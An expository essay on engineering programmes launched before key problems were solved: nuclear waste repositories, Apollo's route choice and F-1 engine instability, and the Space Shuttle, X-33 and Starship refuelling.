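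Waste disposal did not seem urgent. Utilities expected to send their used fuel away for reprocessing, which separates reusable uranium and plutonium from the waste, so they built pools to hold only a few years' worth. Few scientists wanted to work on waste. Carroll Wilson, the first general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), later recalled that the work was not glamorous and offered no careers.

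The AEC chose its first site under political pressure. After a fire at a Colorado weapons plant in 1969, it sent a large amount of contaminated debris to Idaho, whose politicians wanted the waste removed. In 1970 the AEC announced that it would probably use an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, where Oak Ridge scientists had already tested the effect of hot fuel on the salt.

The tests had gone well, but the site had problems they could not detect. State geologists pointed out that drillers looking for oil and gas had left holes through the salt, some of which would be hard to find and plug. A neighbouring company mined salt by pumping water underground, and a large amount of that water had disappeared. If water reached the waste, it could dissolve the surrounding salt. The AEC gave up on Lyons in 1972.

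### The American deadline of 1998

Congress tried to force a solution to waste disposal with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Utilities would pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the Department of Energy would start taking their used fuel by 31 January 1998. The department was to compare several sites on technical grounds.

In 1987 the Department of Energy still had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, in Texas, Washington State and Nevada. Congress then told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The speaker of the House of Representatives came from Texas and the majority leader came from Washington State, while Nevada had little influence. The 1998 deadline for accepting waste passed without a repository, and the department did not apply for a licence until 2008. By then a Nevada senator, Harry Reid, was leading the Senate,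 and President Barack Obama's administration moved to cancel the project in 2010. Congress stopped funding it the following year.

The United States now has about 95,000 metric tons of used fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). This is consistent with GAO's 2021 figure of about 86,000 tons and growth of roughly 2,000 tons a year. Both totals exceed the 70,000-ton limit that the 1982 law set for Yucca Mountain until a second repository opened.

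Utilities sued the government for failing to collect their spent fuel, and the courts agreed that it had broken its contracts. By September 2024 the government had paid about $11 billion in damages, and the Department of Energy expected to owe tens of billions more.

### Finland's repository

On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto, as the world's first permanent repository for used reactor fuel. Construction had begun 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), and preparations had taken more than 40 years.

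Workers will seal the spent fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep in the bedrock (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which will fill about 3,300 canisters. Disposal should continue until the 2120s.

Onkalo has not yet taken any fuel. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator must first inspect the facility, and that Posiva, its operator, has given no detailed schedule for starting. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027. Finland has missed its own dates. Posiva applied for a licence that would start in March 2024. The government originally asked for the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023, but the regulator did not finish it until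 August 2026.

### Is the obstacle mainly political?

Supporters of nuclear power reply that the delay has done little harm. Used fuel sits in a pool for several years, until its decay heat is low enough for air to cool it, and operators can then move it into steel and concrete casks. American plants have stored fuel in such casks since 1986, and no member of the public is known to have died from radiation as a result. These supporters argue that engineers already know how to bury the fuel but that politicians have prevented it.

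Finland's progress supports this view. So does a repository in New Mexico that has taken long-lived waste from weapons production since 1999, though a drum burst there in 2014 and closed it for nearly three years. NRC staff who reviewed Yucca Mountain concluded by early 2015 that its design met the long-term safety requirements. But they advised against authorizing construction because the Department of Energy did not control the necessary land and water rights.

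But geology was a large part of the trouble at Lyons. At Yucca Mountain, water seemed to move through the rock faster than planners had first assumed, and the Department of Energy added titanium shields to the design to keep drips off the canisters. Until there is a repository, the waste also has to be kept in storage, with guards, inspections and eventually new casks. A good record over forty years is only weak evidence that storage will remain safe for the next few hundred.

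Since 1987 politics has probably been the larger obstacle in the United States. But public consent is part of the critical subproblem, because a repository cannot take waste if no community will accept it. Finland gave local councils a veto and chose Eurajoki, a municipality that already had reactors and agreed to host the site. Congress chose Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants, and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002.

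### Why delay cost so little and lasted so long

The $11 billion in damages is small relative to the electricity American reactors produce, which is roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Spread over their output between the missed deadline and 2024, it comes to about a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or half the fee that utilities were paying for disposal. The people who could end the delay also pay little for it. The damages come from general taxation, so Nevada's politicians bear almost none of the expense, and utilities can recover much of what they spend on storage.

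The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeatedly pushed back the date by which it expected a nuclear waste repository to open. In 1984 it said it was reasonably confident that one would be open by 2007–09. In 1990 it changed this to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and in 2010 to "when necessary". A federal court rejected the 2010 version in 2012 because the NRC had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for two years while it studied the question, then concluded that plants could store fuel safely for as long as necessary and resumed licensing.

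Emergency cooling had a different history because objectors could use it to delay individual plants, and the AEC needed an answer to get those plants running. California tried to create the same pressure over waste in 1976, when it banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their spent fuel. The ban did not apply to plants already operating or under construction, so those plants could still add to the waste.

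## Apollo: a deadline set before the method of reaching the Moon was chosen

Utilities could run reactors for decades without a place to bury the fuel, but most of Apollo's open problems were blocking ones. The programme could not reach the Moon with a rocket that was too small or an engine that exploded, and it had a public deadline. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. By then American astronauts had made one spaceflight, a fifteen-minute flight twenty days earlier that did not reach orbit.

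*Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), a history of how NASA chose its route to the Moon, reports that the agency was not sure how to carry out such a mission. Robert Gilruth, who led the group in charge of crewed spacecraft, heard the speech over an aircraft radio and was aghast. NASA had been studying lunar missions since 1959, but at least five large problems remained.

| Open problem | Position in May 1961 | What settled it |
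|---|---|---|
| Route to the Moon | Rival plans, with most planners favouring a direct flight | NASA's decision of July 1962 |
| Rendezvous in orbit | Nobody had brought two spacecraft together | Gemini flights, 1965–66 |
| A large enough engine | A prototype had briefly reached full thrust, but burning was often unstable | A new injector, approved in 1965 |
| Guidance | Missiles could hit targets on Earth, but nobody had steered a crew to the Moon | Apollo 8, December 1968 |
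| The lunar surface | Nobody knew whether it would support a lander | Uncrewed landings in 1966 |

NASA hired an MIT laboratory to develop Apollo's guidance system. The laboratory had worked on the Polaris missile and had designed a computer for an uncrewed Mars probe that never flew. The condition of the lunar surface was a matter of luck, because engineers could not change it. Some scientists feared that a lander would sink into deep dust, and this was not resolved until the lander's design was well advanced.

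### Why mass decided the route

NASA considered three main routes. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a large spacecraft straight to the Moon, and the whole crew would land in it and fly it home. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the parts of that spacecraft, and the crew would assemble them in Earth orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander and then flew back up to meet it.

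The third route was attractive because everything that lands on the Moon and leaves again needs a lot of fuel. To change its speed by Δv, a rocket with exhaust speed v must start with e^(Δv/v) times its final mass. Descending from a low lunar orbit takes about 2 km/s, and returning to it takes about the same. With an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, the mass ratio for the round trip is e^(4/3), or about 3.8. So every tonne that goes down and comes back requires 2.8 tonnes of propellant in lunar orbit, before counting tanks and engines.

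The command module, the capsule in which the crew returned to Earth, weighed about 5.6 tonnes because it needed a heat shield and room for three people. Taking it to the lunar surface and back would have required nearly 16 tonnes of propellant. The lander that NASA built weighed only about 15 tonnes with its fuel. The other two routes also required landing the fuel for the journey home. John Houbolt, the NASA engineer who campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous, calculated that it would cut the mass leaving Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5 (Hansen).

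That saving determined which rocket NASA needed. Direct ascent required Nova, a proposed rocket with about 12 million pounds of thrust, which NASA's *60 years ago* describes as nearly twice the capacity of the Saturn V. Earth-orbit rendezvous needed more than one launch of a large Saturn, while lunar-orbit rendezvous needed a single Saturn V.

Most of the experts who first looked at Houbolt's idea, lunar-orbit rendezvous, rejected it. In early 1961 a committee under George Low, NASA's keenest advocate of a landing, asked one of its members to study it. He advised against it, and the committee recommended direct ascent. Low later called this a mistaken technical judgement and blamed himself for relying on one person. In June another committee ranked lunar-orbit rendezvous well behind two versions of Earth-orbit rendezvous, and none of its six voting members put it first. Hansen reports that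 one of them recalled thinking it too risky when no American had yet orbited the Earth. The crew might be stranded if a rendezvous failed near the Moon, whereas they could come home from a failure near Earth.

This objection was serious, but it left out the danger of the alternatives. Both other routes required the crew to land a large rocket stage with the command module on top. Gilruth's engineers came to think this was not feasible and changed their minds about lunar-orbit rendezvous. Wernher von Braun surprised his own staff by agreeing in June 1962. His centre in Alabama was developing the Saturn rockets and had something to lose, because Earth-orbit rendezvous would have used more of them.

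NASA's managers then compared the routes in detail. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, reports that they expected lunar-orbit rendezvous to cost $9.2 billion, compared with $10.6 billion for either alternative, and to achieve a landing six to eight months sooner. They thought any of the routes could work with enough time and money, so the deadline was a major factor in the choice. NASA announced its decision on 11 July 1962, almost fourteen months after Kennedy's speech. It also ordered urgent studies of a two-man spacecraft as a backup, and its administrator called the decision tentative. The White House's science advisers kept pressing NASA to reconsider.

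Delaying the choice was useful. If NASA had started building Nova in 1961, as its committees' advice implied, it would have spent heavily on a rocket it did not need. But NASA could not wait much longer, because engineers could not settle the spacecraft's design until they knew how it would reach the Moon.

### How Gemini tested rendezvous first

When NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous, nobody had performed a rendezvous in space. But NASA had already approved Gemini, a series of two-person flights in Earth orbit that would test rendezvous, in December 1961. Houbolt had been asking for such a test since 1959, when he proposed one to another NASA committee, which showed little interest.

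Rendezvous is hard for a pilot because orbital motion is counterintuitive. If a spacecraft behind its target speeds up, it climbs into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it falls further behind. To catch up, the pilot has to slow down, drop into a lower and faster orbit, and climb back at the right moment. In June 1965 the crew of Gemini 4 tried to approach a spent rocket stage by pointing their spacecraft at it and thrusting. They used much of their fuel and never reached it.

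In December 1965 Gemini 6 used a planned series of engine firings to come within about a foot of Gemini 7. The following March Neil Armstrong docked Gemini 8 with an uncrewed target. A thruster then failed to shut off and spun the spacecraft about once a second. Armstrong stopped the spin with the thrusters meant for re-entry, so the crew had to come home early. By November 1966 astronauts had docked on four flights and tried several ways of approaching a target.

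None of these crews had to complete the rendezvous to survive. Each Gemini capsule had a heat shield, so a crew that missed the target could still return to Earth. That changed in March 1969, when two Apollo 9 astronauts flew the lander more than 100 miles from their command module. The lander had no heat shield, so they had to rejoin the command module to get home. Apollo 10 repeated the manoeuvre in lunar orbit in May, without landing.

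Gemini cost about $1.3 billion, nearly as much as lunar-orbit rendezvous was supposed to save. But Earth-orbit rendezvous would also have needed practice flights, and Gemini tested spacewalks and two-week missions too. Lunar-orbit rendezvous also required a separate lander, which the Apollo 13 crew used as a lifeboat to survive after an oxygen tank exploded in 1970. They would not have had one on either of the other routes.

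### Why the F-1 engine kept destroying itself

The Saturn V's first stage needed five F-1 engines, each with 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The Air Force had begun studying an engine of this class in 1955, about six years before Kennedy set his deadline. Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, had tested full-size parts by the time NASA took over the project. NASA had also tried to keep the engine conventional, with kerosene and liquid oxygen as propellants, and the main novelty was its size.

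The engine's size was enough to cause trouble. The injector, a metal plate about a metre across at the top of the combustion chamber, sprayed in the propellants through thousands of small holes. The propellants burned at about 77 times atmospheric pressure, and any slight unevenness in the burning sent a pressure wave around the chamber. As the wave passed through the spray, it could break up the droplets and mix the propellants faster, which made them burn faster. The extra heat arrived where the pressure was already high and strengthened the wave, a process engineers call combustion instability.

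The wave went around roughly 500 times a second. It grew if the burning added more energy on each lap than the chamber absorbed, and died away if it added less. With a net gain of only 5% per lap, the wave would double in about 28 milliseconds and grow more than tenfold in a tenth of a second. In practice the pressure swings could exceed the average pressure in the chamber. The motion drove hot gas against the injector and burned its face, and the vibration could break the engine apart.

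*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) counts 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, 20 of which became unstable without any deliberate disturbance. Rocketdyne tried to scale up the injector from a smaller engine, as Langley had scaled up his model aircraft, but the larger version was less stable. Early in 1961 one of the president's science advisers suggested that the F-1 might be too big to work. NASA's deputy administrator replied that such troubles were normal as long as the developers tried several solutions.

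New designs seemed to have controlled the problem until 28 June 1962, when instability destroyed an engine on its test stand in California. The destruction took a quarter of a second, according to HistoryNet. NASA's managers had agreed on lunar-orbit rendezvous six days earlier, and their plan depended on this type of engine.

### Bombs, baffles and 2,000 tests

Within three weeks NASA had convened a committee under Jerry Thomson, one of its engineers, with members from the Air Force, industry and universities. Rocketdyne took two senior engineers, Paul Castenholz and Dan Klute, off their other work to lead its own team. The resulting programme, Project First, began in October.

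Von Braun told NASA headquarters in November that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of instability. Engineers had to work by trial and error, and a cure for one engine usually did not work on another. Two more engines had been lost by the end of January 1963, when Brainerd Holmes, the head of crewed spaceflight, asked whether to start work on a backup. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) recounts that the engineers persuaded him a backup would take effort away from fixing the F-1. NASA therefore relied on a single engine whose main fault nobody could explain, which was probably the riskiest decision in the programme.

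The engineers first struggled to tell whether a change had helped, because an engine could run well many times and then fail. If an engine runs 300 times without going unstable, we can be about 95% confident that the risk of instability is below 1% per run. With five engines on each rocket, a 1% risk per engine is a risk of nearly 5% per launch. Testing each new injector this many times would have taken far too long.

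Instead, the engineers set off a small bomb inside the running engine and timed how long the engine took to settle. The usual charge weighed less than a gram and roughly doubled the chamber pressure for a moment. The engineers could now learn about a rare event from a single test instead of waiting for it to happen by chance.

The most important feature was a set of baffles, copper walls about 7.6 centimetres long that divided the face of the injector into 13 compartments. They impeded the sideways movement of gas where the spray was most sensitive. No injector without baffles recovered from a bomb. The first baffled version didn't recover either, and it became unstable without a bomb more often than the flat injector did, though the waves were weaker.

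The team then changed how the propellants entered the chamber. Larger holes made the fuel enter more slowly and in bigger drops, which took longer to evaporate and burned farther from the injector. With baffles and larger fuel holes, one injector settled in 183 milliseconds on average. After the team slowed the fuel further and changed the angle of its jets, a similar injector averaged 27 milliseconds. In later tests, tilting the oxygen jets away from the baffles cut the time from about 60 milliseconds to under 13. Oefelein and Yang call this the main reason for the stability of the design that NASA approved in January 1965.

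Some of these changes caused new problems. Larger fuel holes reduced performance and were followed by repeated surges of pressure, which the engineers traced mostly to excess fuel on the chamber wall. Another change brought a persistent but mostly harmless buzz that they never fully explained. The final version consistently settled within the 45 milliseconds the specification allowed, whereas instability in some early tests had lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds.

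The F-1 needed about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them during Project First. The team tried 14 spray patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, but ran over 90% of Project First's tests on two closely related patterns. The testing was closer to Scherer's model of trying designs in sequence than to running many at once. It worked because each failure destroyed only an injector or an engine, and the team learned from it.

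Theory did help. Researchers at Princeton, for instance, had found that burning close to the injector encouraged the waves. But nobody could calculate in advance whether a given injector would be stable. In 1967 a Rocketdyne executive admitted that the causes were "still not completely understood", and in 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered prediction a significant challenge. Even so, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs without any instability, according to Space War.

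The engineers could manage without a full theory because an engine on a test stand burns the same propellants at the same pressure as an engine in flight. They could test the engine thousands of times under nearly the same conditions as in flight, with nobody aboard.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire in their spacecraft during a launch-pad rehearsal for a flight due on 21 February. The rocket contained no fuel, and the review board found that the organisations in charge of the test had "failed to identify it as being hazardous" (Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*). They had therefore not arranged the usual emergency precautions.

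The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, so the crew were breathing about five times as much oxygen as in ordinary air. Many materials that smoulder in air burn fiercely in those conditions. The investigators never identified the spark for certain. BTW Media lists the six conditions the board blamed, including exposed wiring, a large amount of flammable material and a poor means of escape. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut.

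Engineers knew that pure oxygen was dangerous, but nobody had listed fire as an unsolved problem. A Senate committee, in a report that NASA has put online, concluded that years of success with pure oxygen had "led to overconfidence and complacency". Mercury and Gemini had used it without a fire, but even a hundred tests without a fire would still be consistent with a 3% risk per test, by the same arithmetic as for the engines. Nobody had deliberately started a fire in a test cabin to see what would happen, as Rocketdyne had deliberately triggered combustion instability in the F-1.

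This was a non-blocking problem, since a flammable cabin worked normally until something ignited it. The fire killed the crew, but the programme could recover because the burned spacecraft was on the ground, where investigators could take it apart piece by piece with the support of about 1,500 people. A fire on the way to the Moon would also have killed the crew, and it would have left almost no evidence.

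NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. The board pointed out that a quick escape helps only on the ground, so engineers also had to make a fire less likely and less severe. They replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and plumbing, and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. After they set test fires in a full-size mock-up of the cabin, NASA replaced the pure oxygen used in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. NASA (1968) reports that it also reviewed the whole programme and its management.

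The pause delayed the program less than it might have, because the lander was late and the Saturn V had not yet flown. Work on both continued while engineers rebuilt the command module.

### What made the bet a good one

Money was necessary but not sufficient. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, and most of that went to Apollo, which cost about $25 billion in all. The nuclear aircraft also had generous funding, but its designers never solved its weight problem.

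Apollo's planners had a better reason for confidence, because the physics of getting to the Moon was well known. They could use decades-old equations to calculate the fuel each route needed, and the amounts were large but achievable. Combustion instability was the main exception, but engineers had smaller engines that worked and a way to test the large one.

The Soviet lunar programme faced the same physics as Apollo. Its rocket, the N-1, used 30 smaller engines in the first stage to avoid needing a huge one. But the Soviets never fired the complete stage on the ground, whereas NASA test-fired the whole first stage of the Saturn V. The N-1 launched four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time. The missing ground tests were probably only part of the reason, because smaller budgets and rivalry between designers also hurt the Soviet effort.

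Ground tests also missed problems with the Saturn V. On its second uncrewed flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length and two upper-stage engines shut down early. NASA found the causes, tested its fixes on the ground and put three astronauts on the next Saturn V, which went to the Moon in December. By then NASA was accepting more risk to meet the deadline.

The deadline was less rigid than it looked. An early draft of Kennedy's speech aimed for 1967, and NASA asked for looser wording. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the final deadline, so the original target would have been hopeless. Missing the deadline would have been embarrassing, and the Soviets might have landed first, but a landing in 1971 would still have achieved the goal of reaching the Moon. Kennedy's bet was therefore safer than his speech suggests, because NASA was much more likely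 to reach the Moon eventually than to do it by 1969. Delay also endangered no one, so NASA could stop for twenty months after the fire.

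## Reusable spacecraft: the Space Shuttle, the X-33 and Starship

Each Apollo mission discarded its rocket and brought home only a small capsule, which never flew again. NASA wanted later vehicles to fly many times, so that each trip would cost far less. It has since backed three attempts, each while a critical subproblem was still unsolved: the Space Shuttle, the X-33 and SpaceX's Starship.

### Why reuse is hard

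A spacecraft in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s, which gives each kilogram about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, more than twice what it takes to boil away a kilogram of aluminium. The spacecraft has to lose nearly all of this energy on the way down. A blunt shape leaves most of the heat in the air, but the surface still gets hotter than aluminium can withstand. Apollo's capsules had shields that carried heat away as they charred and wore off, which worked very well but for only one flight.

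A reusable vehicle needs a heat shield that survives reentry, engines that last, and wings or spare fuel for landing, all of which add weight. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.2 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A single-stage rocket burning hydrogen, with an average exhaust speed of 4.3 km/s, reaches orbit with e^(−9.2/4.3), or about 11.8%, of its launch mass. If its tanks, engines and heat shield make up 10% of launch mass, the cargo can be 1.8%. If that hardware is a tenth heavier than planned, the cargo falls by more than half, to 0.8%.

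Dropping empty stages on the way up makes reaching orbit easier, but every extra kilogram on the part that reaches orbit still means a kilogram less cargo. The Shuttle's orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, weighed nearly 80 tonnes empty, while the heaviest cargo it ever carried weighed about 23 tonnes.

### The Shuttle's heat shield and engines

President Richard Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. NASA had wanted a fully reusable vehicle, but the White House would not pay to develop one. NASA instead built a cheaper design with a reusable orbiter, a fuel tank that burned up after each launch, and two solid-fuel boosters that ships recovered from the sea.

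The Shuttle's main engines did not exist when the program began. They had to burn hydrogen at about 200 times atmospheric pressure, compared with 77 for the F-1, and be reusable for dozens of flights. Rocketdyne began testing complete engines in 1975 and lost several to fires and broken pumps. By the first launch, it had run them for a total of more than 100,000 seconds. As with the F-1, engineers could find the faults on a test stand without risking a crew.

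The heat shield was harder to test as a whole. Lockheed had made samples of a very light insulation from silica fibres, but nobody had covered a spacecraft with it. A tile of this material is mostly empty space, so heat passes through it slowly. At 1,260°C, its black glass coating radiates roughly 270 kilowatts per square metre, nearly as fast as the heat arrives. The rest soaks inwards so slowly that the aluminium underneath stays below about 180°C until after landing. The nose and the front edges of the wings got too hot even for tiles, so NASA used reinforced carbon panels there.

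Engineers could not glue the rigid, brittle silica tiles directly to the aluminium skin, because the tiles would crack when the aluminium expanded. When warmed by 150°C, a 15-centimetre strip of aluminium grows by about half a millimetre, while silica hardly grows at all. Engineers therefore glued each of the roughly 31,000 tiles to a felt pad and the pad to the skin, so that the felt absorbed the movement.

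In March 1979 NASA flew *Columbia*, the first orbiter built to go to space, from California to Florida on the back of a Boeing 747. Thousands of tiles were still missing, and workers had filled many of the gaps with temporary foam blocks. Many of the blocks and some of the tiles came off during a trial flight before the journey.

The engineers' calculations were more worrying than the losses. Launch forces on the tiles would be higher than expected, and the attachment was weaker. The tiles and the glue were each strong enough, but manufacturers had made the felt beneath the tiles by punching fibres through it with needles, which left stiff bundles that pulled on small spots of each tile's underside. A tile would therefore tear just above the glue at about half the load its material could bear.

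Technicians strengthened weak tiles by brushing a silica mixture into the underside, where it hardened into a dense layer that spread the load. To find the weak tiles, they attached a suction device to each one, pulled with more than the force expected in flight, and listened for breaking fibres. NASA also tested patches of tiles on fighter aircraft, flown fast enough to reproduce the air loads of a launch. Workers had to remove thousands of tiles, and at first each worker installed fewer than two a week.

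In 1972 NASA planned for the Shuttle to reach orbit in 1978, but the first to do so, *Columbia*, launched on 12 April 1981. NASA had hoped to use the Shuttle to push the Skylab space station into a higher orbit, but because of the delay, the Shuttle was not ready before Skylab fell to Earth in July 1979.

NASA had solved the tile attachment problem, three years late, but had not planned an uncrewed test in orbit. The first launch therefore carried two astronauts, and their return was the solution's first test in a real re-entry. *Columbia* lost 16 tiles and about 150 others were damaged, but none of the losses was in a place where it was fatal.

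### Cheap and frequent flights never came

NASA had promoted the Shuttle to the White House and Congress as a cheap way to reach orbit, but the Shuttle did far worse on that promise.

| | Plan in the early 1970s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | About 50 | 4.5 on average, 9 in the best year |
| Time between flights of one orbiter | Two weeks | 54 days at best |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 prices | Under $60 million | About $1.2 billion |

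The last figure comes from Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly, who in 2011 added up the programme's spending. It excludes development costs, and including them raises the average to about $1.5 billion.

The cost per flight depends heavily on the flight rate. If a programme spends F a year on staff and buildings, and each flight adds m, then n flights a year cost m + F/n each. At 4.5 flights a year, the Shuttle cost about $5.4 billion a year. If it had flown the 50 times a year that NASA promised, each flight would have cost about $108 million, even if the extra flights had added nothing to the annual bill. The low flight rate therefore explains most of the gap between the actual cost per flight and the target, but at the promised rate each flight would still have cost at least 80% more than the target.

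The hardware was part of the trouble. After every landing, technicians inspected the tiles one by one and took the engines out for checks. The cheaper 1972 design also needed a new fuel tank for every flight. Demand was also a problem. The forecast of 50 flights assumed that the Shuttle would launch nearly every American satellite, and NASA needed a high number to justify the investment. After the *Challenger* accident killed seven astronauts in 1986, the government moved most commercial and military satellites back to ordinary rockets.

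The Shuttle never achieved its original purpose of reaching orbit cheaply, so I don't think its 135 flights and the launch of the Hubble telescope make it a late success. Reaching orbit was a blocking problem that NASA had to solve, but the high cost was a non-blocking one. The programme could continue for thirty years because an expensive Shuttle could still fly and was useful for other work.

### Columbia and the foam

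The Shuttle's fuel tank was coated with insulating foam. The original specification required that nothing break off the tank and hit the orbiter, because the heat shield was fragile. Foam came off on the first flight. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

Engineers treated foam damage as a safety problem at first, but as the orbiters kept returning safely, they gradually came to treat it as a repair job between flights. In 1988 *Atlantis* returned with more than 700 marks on its heat shield and one tile missing, where there happened to be a thick metal plate underneath. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter and dented a booster. Managers asked for a study of the cause but resumed flights before it was finished.

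On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam weighing about three-quarters of a kilogram came off the same area 82 seconds after launch and struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers who saw the film asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. They believed that foam could not do serious harm and that a crew could do little about the damage if it did. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

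The safe flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The board knew of six flights before *Columbia*'s last on which foam had come off that part of the tank. Six safe returns are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a nearly 40% risk of disaster each time. They also weren't six tests of the same thing, because the outcome depended on where the foam hit.

After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a carbon panel from the front of a wing, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA could have run this test at any time in the previous twenty years. Apollo's engineers had set off bombs inside the F-1 engine to provoke a rare failure, but they had to fix that engine before they could fly, whereas NASA never stopped a Shuttle launch because of foam.

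### The X-33's hydrogen tank

In 1996 NASA chose Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, an uncrewed test vehicle about half the size of a planned successor to the Shuttle called VentureStar. VentureStar was to reach orbit in a single stage and return intact. That design left little weight to spare, so its designers wanted to make the liquid hydrogen tanks from carbon fibre and resin instead of metal. The tanks also had to fit inside a wedge-shaped body, so each consisted of several joined lobes instead of a simple cylinder.

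The tank wall had a honeycomb core between two thin carbon-fibre skins. In November 1999 engineers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama filled a tank with liquid hydrogen, at −253°C, and subjected it to the loads it would bear in flight. The tank held, but after they drained it, the outer skin and part of the core peeled away as it warmed up.

The investigators found that cold and pressure had opened tiny cracks in the inner skin, and hydrogen had leaked through them into the honeycomb core. Nitrogen, which NASA used to keep air away from the tank, had also leaked in from outside and condensed. When the wall warmed, the trapped liquid turned to gas and pushed the skin off. The bond between the skin and the core was also weaker than the design required.

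Lockheed Martin proposed to finish the X-33 with aluminium tanks. This would have let NASA test the engines and heat shield, but not the light tank that a single-stage vehicle seemed to need. NASA stopped funding the X-33 in March 2001, and the vehicle never flew. By then NASA had spent about $900 million, and Lockheed Martin and its partners had spent more than $350 million.

The X-33 was a more sensible bet than the Shuttle. NASA tested the riskiest part, the fuel tank, on the ground, so nobody was hurt and NASA learned of the problem before ordering a fleet. But the plan shared a flaw with Langley's, because most of the vehicle was already built when the tank failed. NASA could have tested a full-size tank first for a small part of the money. Better composite tanks were built later, including one 5.5 metres across that Boeing made and NASA tested in 2014, but the VentureStar programme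 had ended by then.

### Starship and the refuelling problem

Starship is the upper stage of a two-stage rocket, and SpaceX intends to reuse both stages. In April 2021 NASA chose Starship to land astronauts on the Moon under the Artemis programme. By then its prototypes had flown only to about ten kilometres, and all four that had tried to land from that height had been destroyed.

Starship uses nearly all its propellant getting to Earth orbit. To go on to the Moon, land and climb back to lunar orbit, it must change speed by roughly another 9 km/s. At an exhaust speed of about 3.7 km/s, the ship must leave Earth orbit with about 11 times its final mass (e^(9/3.7)). A 100-tonne ship therefore needs some 1,000 tonnes of propellant delivered to orbit, which takes ten tanker flights at 100 tonnes each or seventeen at 60 tonnes each.

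According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026), SpaceX plans to put a fuel depot into orbit first. Tankers launched about once a week from Texas and Florida would fill it, and the lander would launch last and refuel there. The Inspector General estimates that this would take 10 to 20 tanker flights, but other estimates differ widely. Greenwood (2026) reports in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that a member of NASA's safety panel suggested as many as 22 launches, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects six to eight. NASA's latest plan also splits the refuelling between two orbits (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*).

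Spacecraft have passed propellant to each other since 1978, but only kinds that stay liquid without extreme cold. Starship burns liquid methane and liquid oxygen, which boil at about −162°C and −183°C, so sunlight on the tanks boils some of the liquid off. Liquid also floats in orbit, and a pump may suck in gas unless the ships fire small thrusters to push the liquid to one end of the tank. The two ships, both very large, also have to dock and join their pipes without leaks. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) notes that Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen, but only between its own tanks.

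The launch rate is critical because propellant boils away in the depot, and SpaceX has not said publicly how it will limit these losses. If the depot lost 3 tonnes a day and each tanker brought 100, then with weekly launches about a fifth of each delivery would boil away, and the lander would need thirteen tanker flights instead of ten. With monthly launches, 90 of the 100 tonnes would be gone before the next tanker arrived. Fast reuse, which the Shuttle did not need, may therefore be a blocking problem for this lander.

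NASA had reasons to accept the risk. The tankers carry no crew, and the transfers happen close to Earth. If a tanker fails, SpaceX can send another unless the accident wrecks the depot. The contract is also fixed-price, so SpaceX pays for most of the overruns. *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the NASA Inspector General's summary of its March 2026 audit, found that the price of SpaceX's contract had risen by only 6%.

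### Starship and Artemis in late 2026

The contract has controlled the price much better than the schedule. In 2021 NASA still aimed to land in 2024. By early 2024 the date was September 2026, and SpaceNews reported that a NASA review had found a nearly one-in-three chance that the lander would be at least a year and a half late. According to New Space Economy, SpaceX had planned to move propellant between two ships in March 2025, then moved the date to March 2026. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the audit office's yearly review of the agency's big projects, found in July that SpaceX still had not made the transfer and was more than a year behind on several key events. SpaceX had lost three Starships in flight tests during 2025 and a fourth on the ground.

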